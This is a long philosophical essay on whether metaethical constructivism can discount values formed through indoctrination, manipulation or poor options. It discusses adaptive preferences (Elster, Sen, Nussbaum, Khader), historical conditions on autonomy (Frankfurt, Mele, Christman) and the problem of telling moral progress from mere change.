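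A constructivist can justify part of the accusation that a value's origin discredits it. Street's example is a man who thinks that belonging to a certain group is a reason to treat someone worse. If this judgment wouldn't survive scrutiny from his other values, it is a mistake. Perhaps he got it from newspapers that invented stories about crime. The constructivist can say that the man would have believed the stories whether or not they were true, and that without them he would see no reason for the bad treatment. Knowing the origin helps us find the mistake, but the mistake itself lies in his false beliefs and what he inferred from them. If he just cares less about that group, and has his facts right, the origin of his attitude gives us no further reason to think it mistaken.

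How far a constructivist can discredit a value by its origin also depends on how much of the person's outlook came from one source. If newspapers gave him one bad opinion, he can test it against values he got elsewhere. If a regime gave him nearly all his values, he would mostly be testing them against each other. The constructivist can't object, as Street does to the realist, that he is reflecting with contaminated values, because that charge requires an independent truth for the values to have strayed from, and the constructivist denies that there is one.

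### Which of the other complaints can she keep?

Constructivism fits best with the view that an origin discredits a value when the person would reject that origin. Scrutiny takes account of all the relevant facts, which can include how the person came to hold the value. Suppose a woman cares about making up her own mind and learns that her employer spent years planting her loyalty to the company. Her loyalty may not survive the discovery, and a constructivist who condemned it would be relying on the woman's own values. The constructivist could condemn it even before the woman found out, because what matters is whether the loyalty would survive informed scrutiny. This gives constructivists a version of Schechter's suggestion that a person must ratify what she wants for its own sake.

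But the complaint is only as strong as the person's objection to the origin. Many devout people are grateful to the parents who raised them in their faith, and learning more about their upbringing would make them more grateful. An indoctrinated subject may feel the same about his schools, especially if they taught him that independent thought is a vice. People who want little because they never had much may also accept that explanation without objecting. The more thoroughly an upbringing shapes someone's values, the less likely those values are to give him grounds for objecting to it.

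A Kantian constructivist can say instead that the tyrant wronged his subjects, if Korsgaard's argument from humanity works, because the tyrant's own standpoint then commits him to respecting theirs. A Humean constructivist can say only what she says about Caligula, that we have reason to stop him, whatever reasons he has himself.

Whoever makes the complaint, it is about what the tyrant did, and discrediting the value he instilled takes a further argument. The man who loves music has a complaint against his teacher, but nothing is wrong with his love of music. A wrong in the history of a value may give its holder a claim to an apology, or to lessons in what the schools left out. It may also bar the wrongdoer from citing the value in his own defence, as under Williams's principle. To conclude that the wrong makes the value incorrect, a constructivist needs a historical condition, under which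 an endorsement counts only if it came about in an acceptable way.

Some constructivists restrict from the start how agreement can come about. Scanlon's test, for example, counts only unforced agreement, but it relies on reasons that a thoroughgoing constructivist can't take for granted. If a tyrant's subjects know how they came to revere him and are glad of it, a thoroughgoing constructivist can object to their reverence only if it conflicts with something else they value.

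## Should we discount values that people adopt because their options are poor?

The tyrant meant to shape his subjects' values, but values can also change without anyone intending it. People who can't have something often stop wanting it, and some come to think they are better off without it. Philosophers call preferences that people form by adjusting to poor options "adaptive preferences". Economists and political philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether to take these preferences at face value. Constructivists have to settle a similar question, because a person whose values formed this way may sincerely endorse them for the rest of her life.

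In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes says that they are sour anyway. In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) uses the fable to criticize the form of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asks why wants should decide who gets what, if what people can get has already shaped their wants. For this kind of utilitarian, nobody loses anything if we fence off the vine, because the fox doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get any, so his indifference is a poor justification for the fence. If people could adapt their wants without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so utilitarianism couldn't choose between policies.

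On Street's theory, the fox in the fable probably has a reason to want the grapes, because he likes ripe grapes and wrongly thinks these are sour. But suppose another fox knows that the grapes are sweet and has lost his taste for sweet things. He makes no factual mistake, so Street has to find some other fault in him or accept that he has no reason to want them.

### Adapting behind one's own back

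Elster objects to only some of the ways people fit their wants to their circumstances. Suppose two marathon runners ruin their knees. One decides not to spend her life resenting it, joins a swimming club, and works at enjoying it until she does. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can be good for her autonomy. The other finds after a few months that marathons seem vain and boring, and believes she never much liked them. Like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, she neither chose nor noticed the change in her preference.

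It is hard to say exactly what separates the two runners. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds several accounts of the difference in Elster's book and thinks none of them works. Elster describes adaptation as a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. He also describes adaptation as unconscious, but most people come to want food unconsciously, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy.

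Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape the fox's preferences, while the planner's preferences about her own preferences shape hers. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, about a woman raised to want to be an obedient wife. She hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If this wish leads her to suppress her dislike without noticing, the result must count as character planning on Elster's account. But she may want to be obedient only because her society offers nothing better to an independent woman, in which case her wish to change her feelings is itself an adaptive preference.

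Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence. An influence on you is covert if it could explain your preference only while you are unaware of it. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting some. If the manager confesses, some people will find the craving silly and others will decide that they like ice cream anyway, but nobody will go on wanting it just because of the frames. Similarly, the fox can't think that the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. But the swimmer can acknowledge that she took up swimming because of her knee and still want to swim.

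A different proposal fits constructivism better, because it concerns whether a person's preferences are coherent rather than where they came from. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn reports the argument, a planner typically adjusts the reasons for her preferences, whereas the fox changes his mind about particular grapes without rethinking what makes grapes good. If so, Street's scrutiny would reveal the fox's inconsistency without considering his past, since his verdict on these grapes conflicts with his own standards. But Colburn agrees with critics who say that this account overlooks some kinds of adaptation. A fox who persuaded himself that sweetness is bad in grapes would have changed his standards along with his verdict, so the two would not conflict.

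Elster also suggests testing whether the preference would change back if the missing option returned. If we lower the vine and the fox eats, his contempt for the grapes depended on the height of the vine. The test is useful, but it doesn't separate the two runners. If a surgeon repaired both knees, the swimmer might go back to marathons, although she did nothing wrong in learning to like swimming. And some adapted preferences would outlast the poverty that produced them. A woman who has eaten last and least for thirty years may go on doing so when there is plenty for everyone.

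### The widows near Calcutta

The economist Amartya Sen thought that deprivation affects real people in much the same way. People who have long been poor or subordinate may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small things, so a survey of their satisfaction can make their lives look much better than they are. His best-known evidence comes from a health survey that government researchers carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reports the results. According to Sen, 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. This surprised him because widows were among the most deprived people in India.

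Nearly all of the gap between the widowers and the widows comes from the answer "indifferent". Sen reports that 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health this way and that no widow did, so about three per cent of the men and 2.5 per cent of the women called themselves ill. The two groups seem to have differed over whether health that was neither good nor bad was worth reporting.

A widow might have failed to mention poor health for several reasons. If she had been underfed since childhood, she might not have known how a healthy person feels. She might have known she was weak and thought nobody wanted to hear about it. Or she might have come to believe that her health didn't matter much. Only the last is a change in her values, and the survey asked about health, not values.

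The survey figures don't show that the widows were in worse health than the widowers. Men could remarry easily and most Hindu widows could not, so the men who remained widowers may have been unusually old or frail, while many of the widows had married much older men and were fairly young. Sen's belief that the widows were worse off rests on other evidence. If he is right, the survey shows that we can't compare the health of two groups just by asking them. The survey is much weaker evidence that either group had changed what it cared about to suit its circumstances.

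The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who worked with Sen on judging policies by what people are able to do and be, uses more detailed cases. She describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They hadn't thought of their situation as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it, and then they began to protest. A constructivist can easily explain why their earlier acceptance was a mistake. The women already cared about their own and their children's health, but they lacked the information linking it to the water.

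### Two people

Suppose that Owen, a climber, fell when he was thirty and has used a wheelchair ever since. For a year he thought his life was over. Ten years later he teaches physics, sings in a choir, and says he is as content as he ever was.

Suppose Ruth's husband hits her when he is angry. Her father hit her mother, and her sisters' husbands hit them. She has no money of her own and nowhere to go. She hates being hit, but she considers it a normal part of marriage and thinks a wife who complains is making a fuss.

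Most people would want to respect Owen's contentment and not to rely on Ruth's acceptance. But both adjusted to circumstances they didn't choose, and both are sincere, so a rule for discounting adaptive preferences has to be based on some difference between them.

### Judging a preference by its origin

Elster's rule discounts a preference if it changed without the person being aware of it. Owen worked at some of his contentment, for instance by making himself go to choir practice when he didn't feel like it. Some of it just happened, as when he noticed one day that climbing films bored him. The rule accepts the contentment he worked at but discounts his boredom with the films, although nothing seems wrong with that boredom. If another man had the same injury and life but had drifted into all of his contentment, the rule would discount all of it.

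Colburn's version does better. Without pretending that the mountains were never any good, Owen can say that he lost interest in climbing because he could no longer climb, and this explanation can stay true after he notices it.

But neither version clearly applies to Ruth. The fox wanted the grapes first and then talked himself out of them. Ruth may never have wanted a husband who didn't hit her, because she had never met a married woman who had one. She may also know exactly where she got her view of marriage and think her mother was right. We could extend the rule to discount whatever people learned growing up under bad conditions. It would then cover Ruth, but we would have to decide which conditions were bad, and that takes a judgment about content.

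### Judging a preference by its content

Nussbaum makes this judgment openly. She lists ten central capabilities that she thinks every person should have, including bodily health, practical reason and security against violent assault. She holds that a preference for doing without them shouldn't guide policy. By this rule, Ruth's acceptance of being hit shouldn't guide policy, however she came to accept it.

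Owen's case depends on how we read the list. It includes being able to move freely from place to place, and someone could conclude that a man who can't walk is missing part of a good life, however content he is. Nussbaum can answer that a wheelchair and a city with ramps give Owen this capability, since they let him get around. This seems right. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticized attempts to dismiss disabled people's testimony as adaptation. People who dismiss it usually assume that a disabled life must be worse, but the testimony is about whether it is worse.

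Serene Khader, who has written the most detailed defence of judging adaptive preferences by their content, tries to limit this danger. On her definition, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and is one she would probably give up after scrutiny and under better conditions. She wants basic flourishing to be defined minimally and vaguely enough for people from very different cultures to accept. Ruth's acceptance of violence probably meets the definition, but Owen's contentment doesn't, because singing in a choir and teaching physics are good ways to flourish.

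Khader's last condition is attractive to a constructivist because it takes Ruth's own standpoint into account. If Ruth would change her mind once she had money, friends and time to think, a constructivist may be able to say that her present view is mistaken by her own standards, but only if the change would come from scrutiny of what Ruth already values. Better conditions might instead give Ruth new values, as the gang would have given the boy who hated cruelty new ones. If Ruth's values would count against the violence only after such a change, the case for calling her present view mistaken depends on the idea of flourishing. A restricted constructivist can take that idea for granted, while a thoroughgoing one would have to derive it from Ruth's standpoint.

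### Leaving it to the person

Donald Bruckner argues that we shouldn't presume there is anything wrong with adaptive preferences. Nearly everybody's tastes and ambitions depend on what was available. People tend to like the food they grew up with, and few people who live a thousand miles from the sea long to be fishermen. It would be strange to conclude that they have no reason to eat their favourite dinner or do the work they enjoy. Bruckner thinks an adaptive preference can be fully rational, and he distinguishes good ones from bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection.

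This is close to what constructivists say about values in general, and it has the same difficulty. Bruckner admits that careless reflection may endorse almost anything, and that requiring reflection with full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He leaves open how much reflection is enough.

Dorsey, who appealed to sociability against Caligula, goes further and thinks philosophers are wrong to blame adaptation. In his view, if something is wrong with the famous cases, it can't be that the preferences are adaptive. He doesn't say whether anything is wrong with them. His conclusion fits Owen and Ruth well, since both adapted and only one worries us.

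Bruckner's rule gives the right answer about Owen, who would endorse his life however long he thought about it. It seems to give a terrible answer about Ruth, who might also endorse her acceptance of her husband's violence. That acceptance combines a false belief that all husbands hit their wives, a possibly true belief that she can't leave, and a judgment that her husband is entitled to hit her. But she still wishes not to be hurt, so she has a reason to leave whenever she safely can, unless something she values more counts against it. Nussbaum describes a similar case, a woman from Gujarat named Vasanti who put up with a violent husband for years. Vasanti thought the violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. People who are resigned in this way may still want what they have stopped hoping for.

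If we correct Ruth's false belief and find her somewhere to live, she may stop thinking that her husband is entitled to hit her. If she doesn't, and nothing else in her standpoint counts against the judgment, Humean constructivists have no stronger objection to it than to the landlord's judgment about his profit. Kantians have a stronger one if Korsgaard's argument works. A woman who thinks that another person may hit her whenever he is angry seems to deny that her own humanity matters, and this conflict is clearer than any in the woman who merely wants little for herself.

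### Is it disrespectful to doubt what people say they want?

Telling someone that her values are a symptom of her poverty can be insulting, and can be a way of not listening to her. If we treat whatever Ruth says in defence of her marriage as further evidence of her adaptation, nothing she says can change our minds. Uma Narayan, a feminist philosopher, complains that Western writers tend to picture women in other cultures either as dupes who want what patriarchy tells them to want or as prisoners who have no choice. She describes veiled women in Old Delhi who dislike some things about the veil and value others, and who understand what they would lose by giving it up. Ruth may be making a similar trade-off. Perhaps she has worked out that she would lose her children if she left, and tells visitors that all marriages are like hers because that is easier than explaining. In that case she has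 made a sensible choice among bad options, and there is no adaptive preference to discount.

Doubting Owen also has practical consequences. Some health services decide which treatments to fund partly by asking how bad it is to live with various conditions, and people with a disability often rate their lives higher than the general public imagines. Officials face an uncomfortable result whether or not they accept these ratings. If they dismiss the ratings as adaptation and use the public's guesses, they imply that Owen is wrong about his own life, and a treatment that extends it will seem less valuable than one that extends the life of a man who can walk. If they accept the ratings, preventing falls like his will seem less valuable.

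Part of the disrespect comes from confusing the judgment that a preference doesn't justify someone's circumstances with the judgment that the preference is mistaken. Elster asked whether the fox's indifference justifies the fence, and we can say that it doesn't without telling the fox that his tastes are mistaken. Owen's contentment with staying in is perfectly reasonable, but the city can't use it as a reason not to build ramps. Nor can a magistrate let Ruth's husband off because she has got used to him, whatever we think about her values. This applies Williams's point about power and acceptance to people's circumstances, even if nobody designed them. We can reject a preference as an excuse for leaving people badly off and still count it as the person's own view of how she should live.

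It also suggests a way to help Ruth without first settling whether she is mistaken. We can give her money of her own, a safe place to go, and the company of women whose husbands don't hit them, and then let her decide. Vasanti eventually left her husband, went back to her family, and earned a living with a sewing machine she bought with a loan from her brothers. If Ruth also leaves, we will have good evidence that her acceptance depended on having no way out. If she has all of this and still goes home believing that her husband is entitled to hit her, we can no longer attribute that belief to her poor options. To reject her belief, we would have to say that he isn't entitled to hit her, which is a claim about the content of her judgment.

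## Can constructivism require a clean history without assuming values of its own?

If Ruth believes that her husband is entitled to hit her, we might object to how she came to believe it instead of arguing about what husbands are entitled to do. Constructivists can make this objection by adding a historical condition to their theory. But then they have to say which histories are acceptable, and on a thoroughgoing constructivist theory nothing is acceptable or unacceptable unless somebody's standpoint makes it so.

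Rawls's gambling example raises this difficulty, since the bets settle who should have the money only if nobody cheats. Suppose one player drugs another's drink, and the drugged man willingly stakes his house and loses it. Most people would say that the winner has no right to the house. But the players couldn't have found out by betting whether drugging an opponent counts as cheating, so they need a rule about cheating before their bets can settle who should have the money.

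### Shafer-Landau's dilemma

In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Shafer-Landau argued that constructivists face a dilemma about the constraints they place on reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, the results of unconstrained reasoning are arbitrary, but any constraints on it are unconstructed, which turns the theory into realism.

Suppose Ilya's schools taught him to revere the tyrant who ran his country, and at fifty he still does. His values are consistent, he knows the relevant facts, including how the schools formed him, and he is grateful to them. Thin constraints require only that reflection be consistent and well informed, so his reverence passes. To exclude it, a constructivist could require that Ilya have grown up hearing other opinions, or that he reflect as an equal among equals. Ilya fails these thicker constraints, but he can ask what makes them the right ones.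 They aren't correct from his standpoint, since he thinks good rulers keep bad ideas away from children. They may be correct from the standpoint of people who grew up hearing many opinions, but if we rely on their verdict, we assume that they are better judges than Ilya, which he denies.

The encyclopedia reports similar objections from other critics. Joseph Raz objected that a constructivist test yields results only by presupposing moral views that we would have to establish independently. Mark Timmons argued that constructivists have no neutral way to choose between competing sets of constructed principles. Ilya's countrymen, for example, could have their own constructivism, in which reflection counts only when loyal teachers guide it, and they would then discount the opinions of everyone who grew up with a free press.

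Southwood thinks that people can disagree about a procedure without disagreeing about values. He imagines two cricket fans, one of whom thinks a batsman is out when the umpire gives him out, and the other when the bowler's appeal is louder than 100 decibels. They disagree about what being out is. In the same way, a constructivist could hold that a clean history is part of what it is for a value to be correct, and deny that this is one of her own values. The position is coherent, but anyone who doubts the decibel rule can check it by watching a match. Watching how people reflect would not settle what correct reflection is in the same way, since we would find Ilya's countrymen consulting their teachers.

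Hussain's *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* describes a similar choice about how constructivists state their conditions. Suppose a constructivist says an endorsement counts only if it arose without undue influence. If she can define "undue influence" in purely descriptive terms, such as drugs, threats and censorship, she has a naturalistic theory, which reduces values to ordinary facts. That may be a good theory, but it isn't the new alternative that ambitious constructivists wanted. If she can't, she is using a normative term, and a realist can offer his own account of what it means. Her remaining option is to be a constructivist about this term too. An influence is then undue if scrutiny would condemn it, that verdict is correct if it would survive further scrutiny, and so on endlessly. Hussain calls this "constructivism all the way down".

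Hussain thinks it takes some work to show that this regress is vicious, but he argues that the view faces a descendant of Bertrand Russell's objection to the coherence theory of truth. Russell pointed out that the false claim that Bishop Stubbs, a Victorian historian, was hanged for murder could fit into a coherent set of propositions. Similarly, Ilya's countrymen could say that loyal scrutiny approves of reverence, that loyal scrutiny approves of loyal scrutiny, and so on indefinitely. Hussain finds it hard to tell whether his objection is fatal, but a constructivist who takes this option still needs a reason to prefer her kind of scrutiny to the kind Ilya learned.

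### Ann and Beth

Perhaps constructivists shouldn't want a historical condition at all. Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), distinguished desires to do things from desires about which desires to act on. One addict takes a drug while wishing that his craving didn't move him, while another has the same craving and is glad to act on it. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict's craving is his own because he identifies with it, and it makes no difference how he came to have the craving or to identify with it. Frankfurt later accepted that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what he then did, since circumstances outside our control form all of us anyway.

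The best-known counterexample comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are philosophers at the same university. Ann works very long hours because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented, but she cares about other things too and works less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has psychologists find out what makes Ann so productive. He then has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's competing values with values like Ann's. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann. Her new values fit together well, and she endorses them on reflection.

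If only the present structure of a person's attitudes matters, as Frankfurt thought, Ann and Beth are equally autonomous. Mele thinks they clearly aren't, and concludes that autonomy depends partly on history. He thinks Beth is less autonomous because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she is practically unable to shed. He makes exceptions for people who arrange such a change themselves, as a smoker might pay a hypnotist, and for people whose earlier values support the change, if nobody had tampered with those values.

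Mele's conclusion is about autonomy, and it may not carry over to correctness. Suppose Ann and Beth could each finish an important book by working through the summer. It would be odd to say that Ann has a reason to finish hers and Beth doesn't. Perhaps Beth is like the man who came to love music after his teacher beat him until he practised. The dean wronged her, but that doesn't make her love of philosophy mistaken.

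A realist can say this easily, because he can think that philosophy is worth doing however a person came to do it. It is harder for a constructivist to say. On her theory, Beth's work matters only because of what Beth values, and we can reasonably ask whether these values are Beth's or the dean's. So the debate about autonomy matters more to constructivists than to realists.

### Christman's test

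John Christman proposed a historical condition that seems to suit constructivists because it doesn't include a list of bad histories. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he held that a desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been paying attention to it. This excludes Beth's new values, since she would have resisted the brainwashing. But it also excludes the Klansman's later, decent values, since his younger self would have resisted the change that produced them.

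In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman required instead that the person would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on how it arose. She is alienated only if she feels and judges that she can't accept the value as part of the story of her life, so disliking its origin isn't enough. Suppose a surgeon learns that her mother had been steering her towards medicine since she was four. She may be annoyed and still think of surgery as hers, or she may feel that she is doing her mother's job. Christman's test relies on the person's own reaction, as does Williams's question of whether people would keep a belief if they understood how they got it.

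The test fails when the process that gave someone a value also gave her the standards by which she judges that process. Suppose Beth sees a film of what the brainwashers did. She may think that the dean behaved monstrously. But since she now ranks philosophy above everything else, she may also think the brainwashing was the best thing that ever happened to her, and dread getting her old values back. If the film upsets her so much that she can't go on with philosophy, that is because the brainwashers left her with a strong dislike of interference, which a more careful team would also have removed.

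Christman anticipates this problem and adds the condition that nothing distorts the person's reflection. But it is hard to say what distorts Beth's. She is as calm, clever and well informed as Ann, and they reason from the same values to the same conclusions. The relevant difference is that somebody installed Beth's standards. If we call that a distortion, we are judging a certain kind of history to be bad on grounds other than Beth's reaction, and we have to explain those grounds.

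He also requires that she would accept the value under a variety of conditions. If these include conditions in which Beth has her old standards, she might well reject her new values. But Ann might also reject her own values if she had Beth's old standards.

### Would a better-informed self judge better?

Several philosophers identify what is good for a person with what she would want if she knew much more. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable and wants milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

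Southwood distinguishes theories like these from constructivism because these theories idealize to find a person's authentic desires, while constructivists look for the outcome of deliberation, such as a decision or an agreement. But a constructivist could borrow the idea of better information, since it looks like a thicker constraint that still contains no values.

Full information would probably make a difference to Ilya. If he vividly understood what the tyrant's prisoners go through, or what a year of ordinary life in a free country is like, his reverence might not last, even if he had never believed anything false. Full information would make less difference to Beth. In a passage that Hussain quotes, Railton explains that something is good for a person because of the facts about the actual person and his circumstances that explain why his informed self would desire it, not because of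 the desire itself. The brainwashers have already changed those facts about Beth.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that the idea of a fully informed self has its own problems. Sobel considered how one person could learn what all her possible lives would be like. If she lived them in turn, her memories of the earlier ones would affect the later ones, and nobody who remembers life in a city can know what it is like never to have left the village. If she forgot each life before starting the next, then remembered them all at once, it isn't clear why we should trust her reaction to such a strange experience. He also worried that someone who knew so much might see ordinary life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and want her actual self to die.

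Rosati argued that a person would need a different character to take in so much, so the actual person has no obvious reason to treat the informed self's wishes as authoritative. Ilya could make this objection. If a year abroad would change what he cares about as well as what he knows, then the man who came back to denounce the tyrant would, like Beth, stand by values that would have appalled him before. Most people would say that Ilya had learned something and that Beth had only changed. But this is a judgment about whose new values are better, or whose way of getting them is, and the constructivist hoped to avoid it by appealing to information.

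Enoch raised a more basic objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). We check the time on a reliable clock in good light because this makes us more likely to get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on our looking. A realist can explain in the same way why he trusts calm, well-informed reflection. An antirealist thinks there are no independent values for such reflection to help us see, so it is unclear why she doesn't let people's actual attitudes determine what is valuable. If she idealizes those attitudes only to avoid embarrassing verdicts about people like Ilya, she is adjusting her theory to fit moral convictions that it doesn't explain.

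Street has a good reply to part of this objection. Her creature that values only survival has a reason to avoid the poisonous plant because of what it already values. People generally value things as they really are, so their own values make the facts relevant. Sobel defended idealizing on roughly these grounds in 2009. But this justifies only as much idealizing as a person's own values call for. If Ilya thinks that learning how foreigners live corrupts people, his values may not call for learning this, and he can say the same about reflecting more suspiciously on his history.

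Constructivists have at least four other ways to answer Shafer-Landau.

### Rely on the person's own second thoughts

A constructivist can do without a historical condition by accepting thin constraints and arguing that they exclude more than they seem to. Most manipulators are less thorough than Beth's brainwashers, and their victims usually keep some values from other sources. For example, the woman whose employer planted her loyalty to the company may care enough about making up her own mind for that loyalty to fail scrutiny.

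Building on Mele's exception for earlier values, we could discount a new value if it bypassed the person's control and nothing she valued before would have supported it. This rule excludes Beth's devotion, and it may spare the Klansman if he changed by thinking. But it gives Beth's old standpoint authority over her new one, and nothing she now values supports that. The rule also doesn't help with Ilya's case, because he had hardly any values before the schools gave him some.

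A constructivist who relies on second thoughts must accept that if Ilya's reverence is coherent, it is correct for him. She can still say that *we* have reason to close the schools, but she can't object on behalf of pupils whom the schools have completely won over.

### Say that she never endorsed anything

Street denies that Joe, who sees no reason to catch the last train, is making a judgment at all. A constructivist could say something similar about Beth. If I take your hand and push a pen across a contract, you haven't signed it. Similarly, if Beth acquired a value in a way that bypassed her reasoning, perhaps she doesn't count as endorsing it. A clean history would then be a constitutive norm of endorsement, and the constructivist wouldn't need to assume a value to support it.

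This is plausible on the morning Beth wakes up. But a year later she has defended her way of life to her friends, turned down holidays, and thought hard about whether it is all worth it. On Greif's reading of Street, a norm is constitutive of valuing if competent speakers would not call something valuing when it broke the norm. Most speakers would say that Beth values philosophy, which is part of what makes her case disturbing.

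If we insist that Beth doesn't endorse the values her brainwashers installed, we get a strange result. The brainwashers also erased the values that used to compete with philosophy, so on Street's theory she may have hardly any reason to do one thing with her working life rather than another. We also lose the ability to criticize endorsements, much as Korsgaard's theory makes it hard to see how anyone could act wrongly. If a clean history is constitutive of endorsing, then Ilya is doing something that looks just like endorsing the tyrant but isn't, so we can't say he endorses wrongly. He can answer, like Enoch's shmagent, that he is happy to go on doing it.

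It is also unclear what counts as bypassing someone's reasoning. All children pick up their first values before they can reason about them, and if this counts, nobody has ever endorsed anything. We could follow Mele and say manipulators bypass capacities the person already has, so raising a baby doesn't bypass its reasoning. But then the tyrant bypassed nothing if he got hold of Ilya when Ilya was two. Once Ilya was older, his teachers could have worked through his reasoning by giving him only selected true facts and valid arguments. So requiring that nobody bypassed a person's reasoning either disqualifies everybody's starting points or permits careful indoctrination.

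### Require principles that everyone can share

O'Neill requires people to use only principles that all of them could follow. This constraint is more substantive, and it seems to come from reasoning itself. A principle of shaping people so that they can't question you seems to violate it, since those people can no longer assess the principle. O'Neill hopes to separate justification from rationalization by submitting claims to free and critical debate. Ilya's reverence depends on the absence of such debate, so his countrymen can't use it to justify the tyrant's rule.

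Shafer-Landau would ask where this constraint gets its authority. O'Neill answers that any defence of the most basic standards of reasoning has to use those standards, so it must be circular. Ilya's countrymen also give a circular defence of loyal scrutiny, but loyal scrutiny has to exclude some questions, while O'Neill's standard lets anyone challenge anything, including the standard itself. This gives us some reason to prefer O'Neill's standard, though perhaps only if we already care about being able to answer people who disagree with us.

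The main problem with this answer is that Ilya may not see why he should have to satisfy foreigners and heretics. To insist that he should, we have to count them among the people whose agreement matters, and that is already a value judgment. Some critics think Kantian constructivism reaches its conclusions only because it assumes a value of this kind, equal respect for persons.

The answer also gives a clearer reason to condemn the manipulator than the value he instils. The dean acted on a principle that he couldn't share with Beth, but anyone could share Beth's devotion to philosophy. A constructivist might accept this result, but she would then be judging Beth's devotion by its content and the dean by what he did, rather than imposing a historical condition on values.

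### Admit one unconstructed value

A constructivist could also accept that her constraints contain a value. She could say that it matters, whatever anyone thinks, that people form their values by their own reasoning, and construct every other value from there. Beth's devotion and Ilya's reverence would then both fail, however content they are. Scanlon holds a view of this general kind. As the encyclopedia explains, he thinks reasoning about reasons needs substantive judgments to work on, so we can't construct them all.

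This answer gives the firmest verdicts, but the constructivist has to give up the claim that all values depend on our valuing things. Even one exception matters because, as Hussain points out, whatever account we give of the materials seems to apply to what we construct from them. If every endorsement has to meet a condition that rests on an independent value, every correct value depends partly on something that nobody constructed. Street's Darwinian dilemma then applies to the independent value. The constructivist also has to explain how people whose own schools praised independent thought can know that they aren't in Ilya's position.

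She could avoid these problems by saying that *we* value independent thought. We would then have a reason not to rely on Ilya's reverence, but his reverence could still be correct for him, and the historical condition would only express our disapproval.

Some people would object to this value. Imagine a monk whose parents gave him to a monastery when he was six, and who has never wanted to work out for himself how to live. His life may be a good one, but the constructivist would have to say that his values are incorrect because of how he got them. And it is hard to stop at one value. If we can know, independently of anyone's standpoint, that it is bad to bypass a person's reasoning, we can presumably also know that it is bad to hit her, which seems at least as obvious. We could then say what is wrong with Ruth's belief without asking how she came to hold it.

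## Can constructivists tell moral progress from mere change?

Societies also change their values and, like Beth after the brainwashing, usually approve of the result. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it for good in 1848. Almost everyone now thinks that both abolitions were improvements and that the restoration was a change for the worse. Constructivists want to agree, but they have to explain what makes this true.

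### Two islands

Imagine two islands that both had slavery in 1780. One abolished it in the 1830s, and its people are now ashamed of having had it. The other abolished it in 1794, restored it in 1802 and still has it, and its people are now ashamed of the eight years without it. People on both islands will say they have made moral progress, and that judgment will fit everything else they value.

Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, hold that a change is progress only if the later state is better overall than the earlier one. They think most Dutch people today would say that the Netherlands has improved morally since the sixteenth century, but they doubt that the sixteenth-century Dutch would agree. If a value is correct because it survives scrutiny from a standpoint, whether a change is progress depends on which period's standpoint counts, as it did for Nadia. If the present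 one always counts, both islands have made progress, which is the symmetry problem. Realists can say that one island is simply wrong, whereas constructivists need something in the islanders' own standpoints, or in how they reflect, to favor one island over the other.

One response is to accept that neither standpoint is more correct than the other. *Not a Good Fix* (Klenk and van de Poel 2023) distinguishes changes in people's convictions about values from changes in the values themselves. Its example is the Junkers G.38, an airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury. Experts in the 1930s thought it excellent, and experts today would call it a poor airliner because it is small and deafening, but they wouldn't say the earlier experts were mistaken. A constructivist could likewise say that slavery was right by the standpoint of 1780 and is wrong by ours. On that view, abolition corrected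 no mistake and only replaced one set of values with another.

Street's theory doesn't force her to say this, because slaves have standpoints too, and their owners may be wrong about the facts. If the slaves on the slave island hate being slaves, they have reason to escape, whatever the owners think. So the two islands are exact mirror images only if the slaves also accept slavery and nobody there is wrong about the facts. This is hard to imagine, but Ruth's marriage shows that people can come to accept very bad treatment.

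### Better people or better arrangements?

Caroline Arruda argued in 2017 that constructivists need to explain moral progress at least as urgently as realists do. In her view, progress requires at a minimum that people have the opportunity to grasp moral facts and act on them, whether or not those facts depend on our minds. For a constructivist, she adds, people must also be able to become motivated by the right kind of moral judgments. Musschenga and Meynen summarize her as holding that progress must therefore be moral improvement, in which agents aspire to be better moral agents. If a government freed its slaves only because the price of sugar had collapsed, many lives would be better, but this wouldn't be the kind of progress Arruda thinks constructivists have to explain.

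Arruda concludes that neither Street's theory nor Korsgaard's can fully account for moral improvement, and that only Bagnoli's constructivism about practical reason can. Her conclusion about Street is understandable, because although a person's values can become better informed and more coherent on Street's theory, a slave owner who suppresses his last scruple may also be making his values more coherent.

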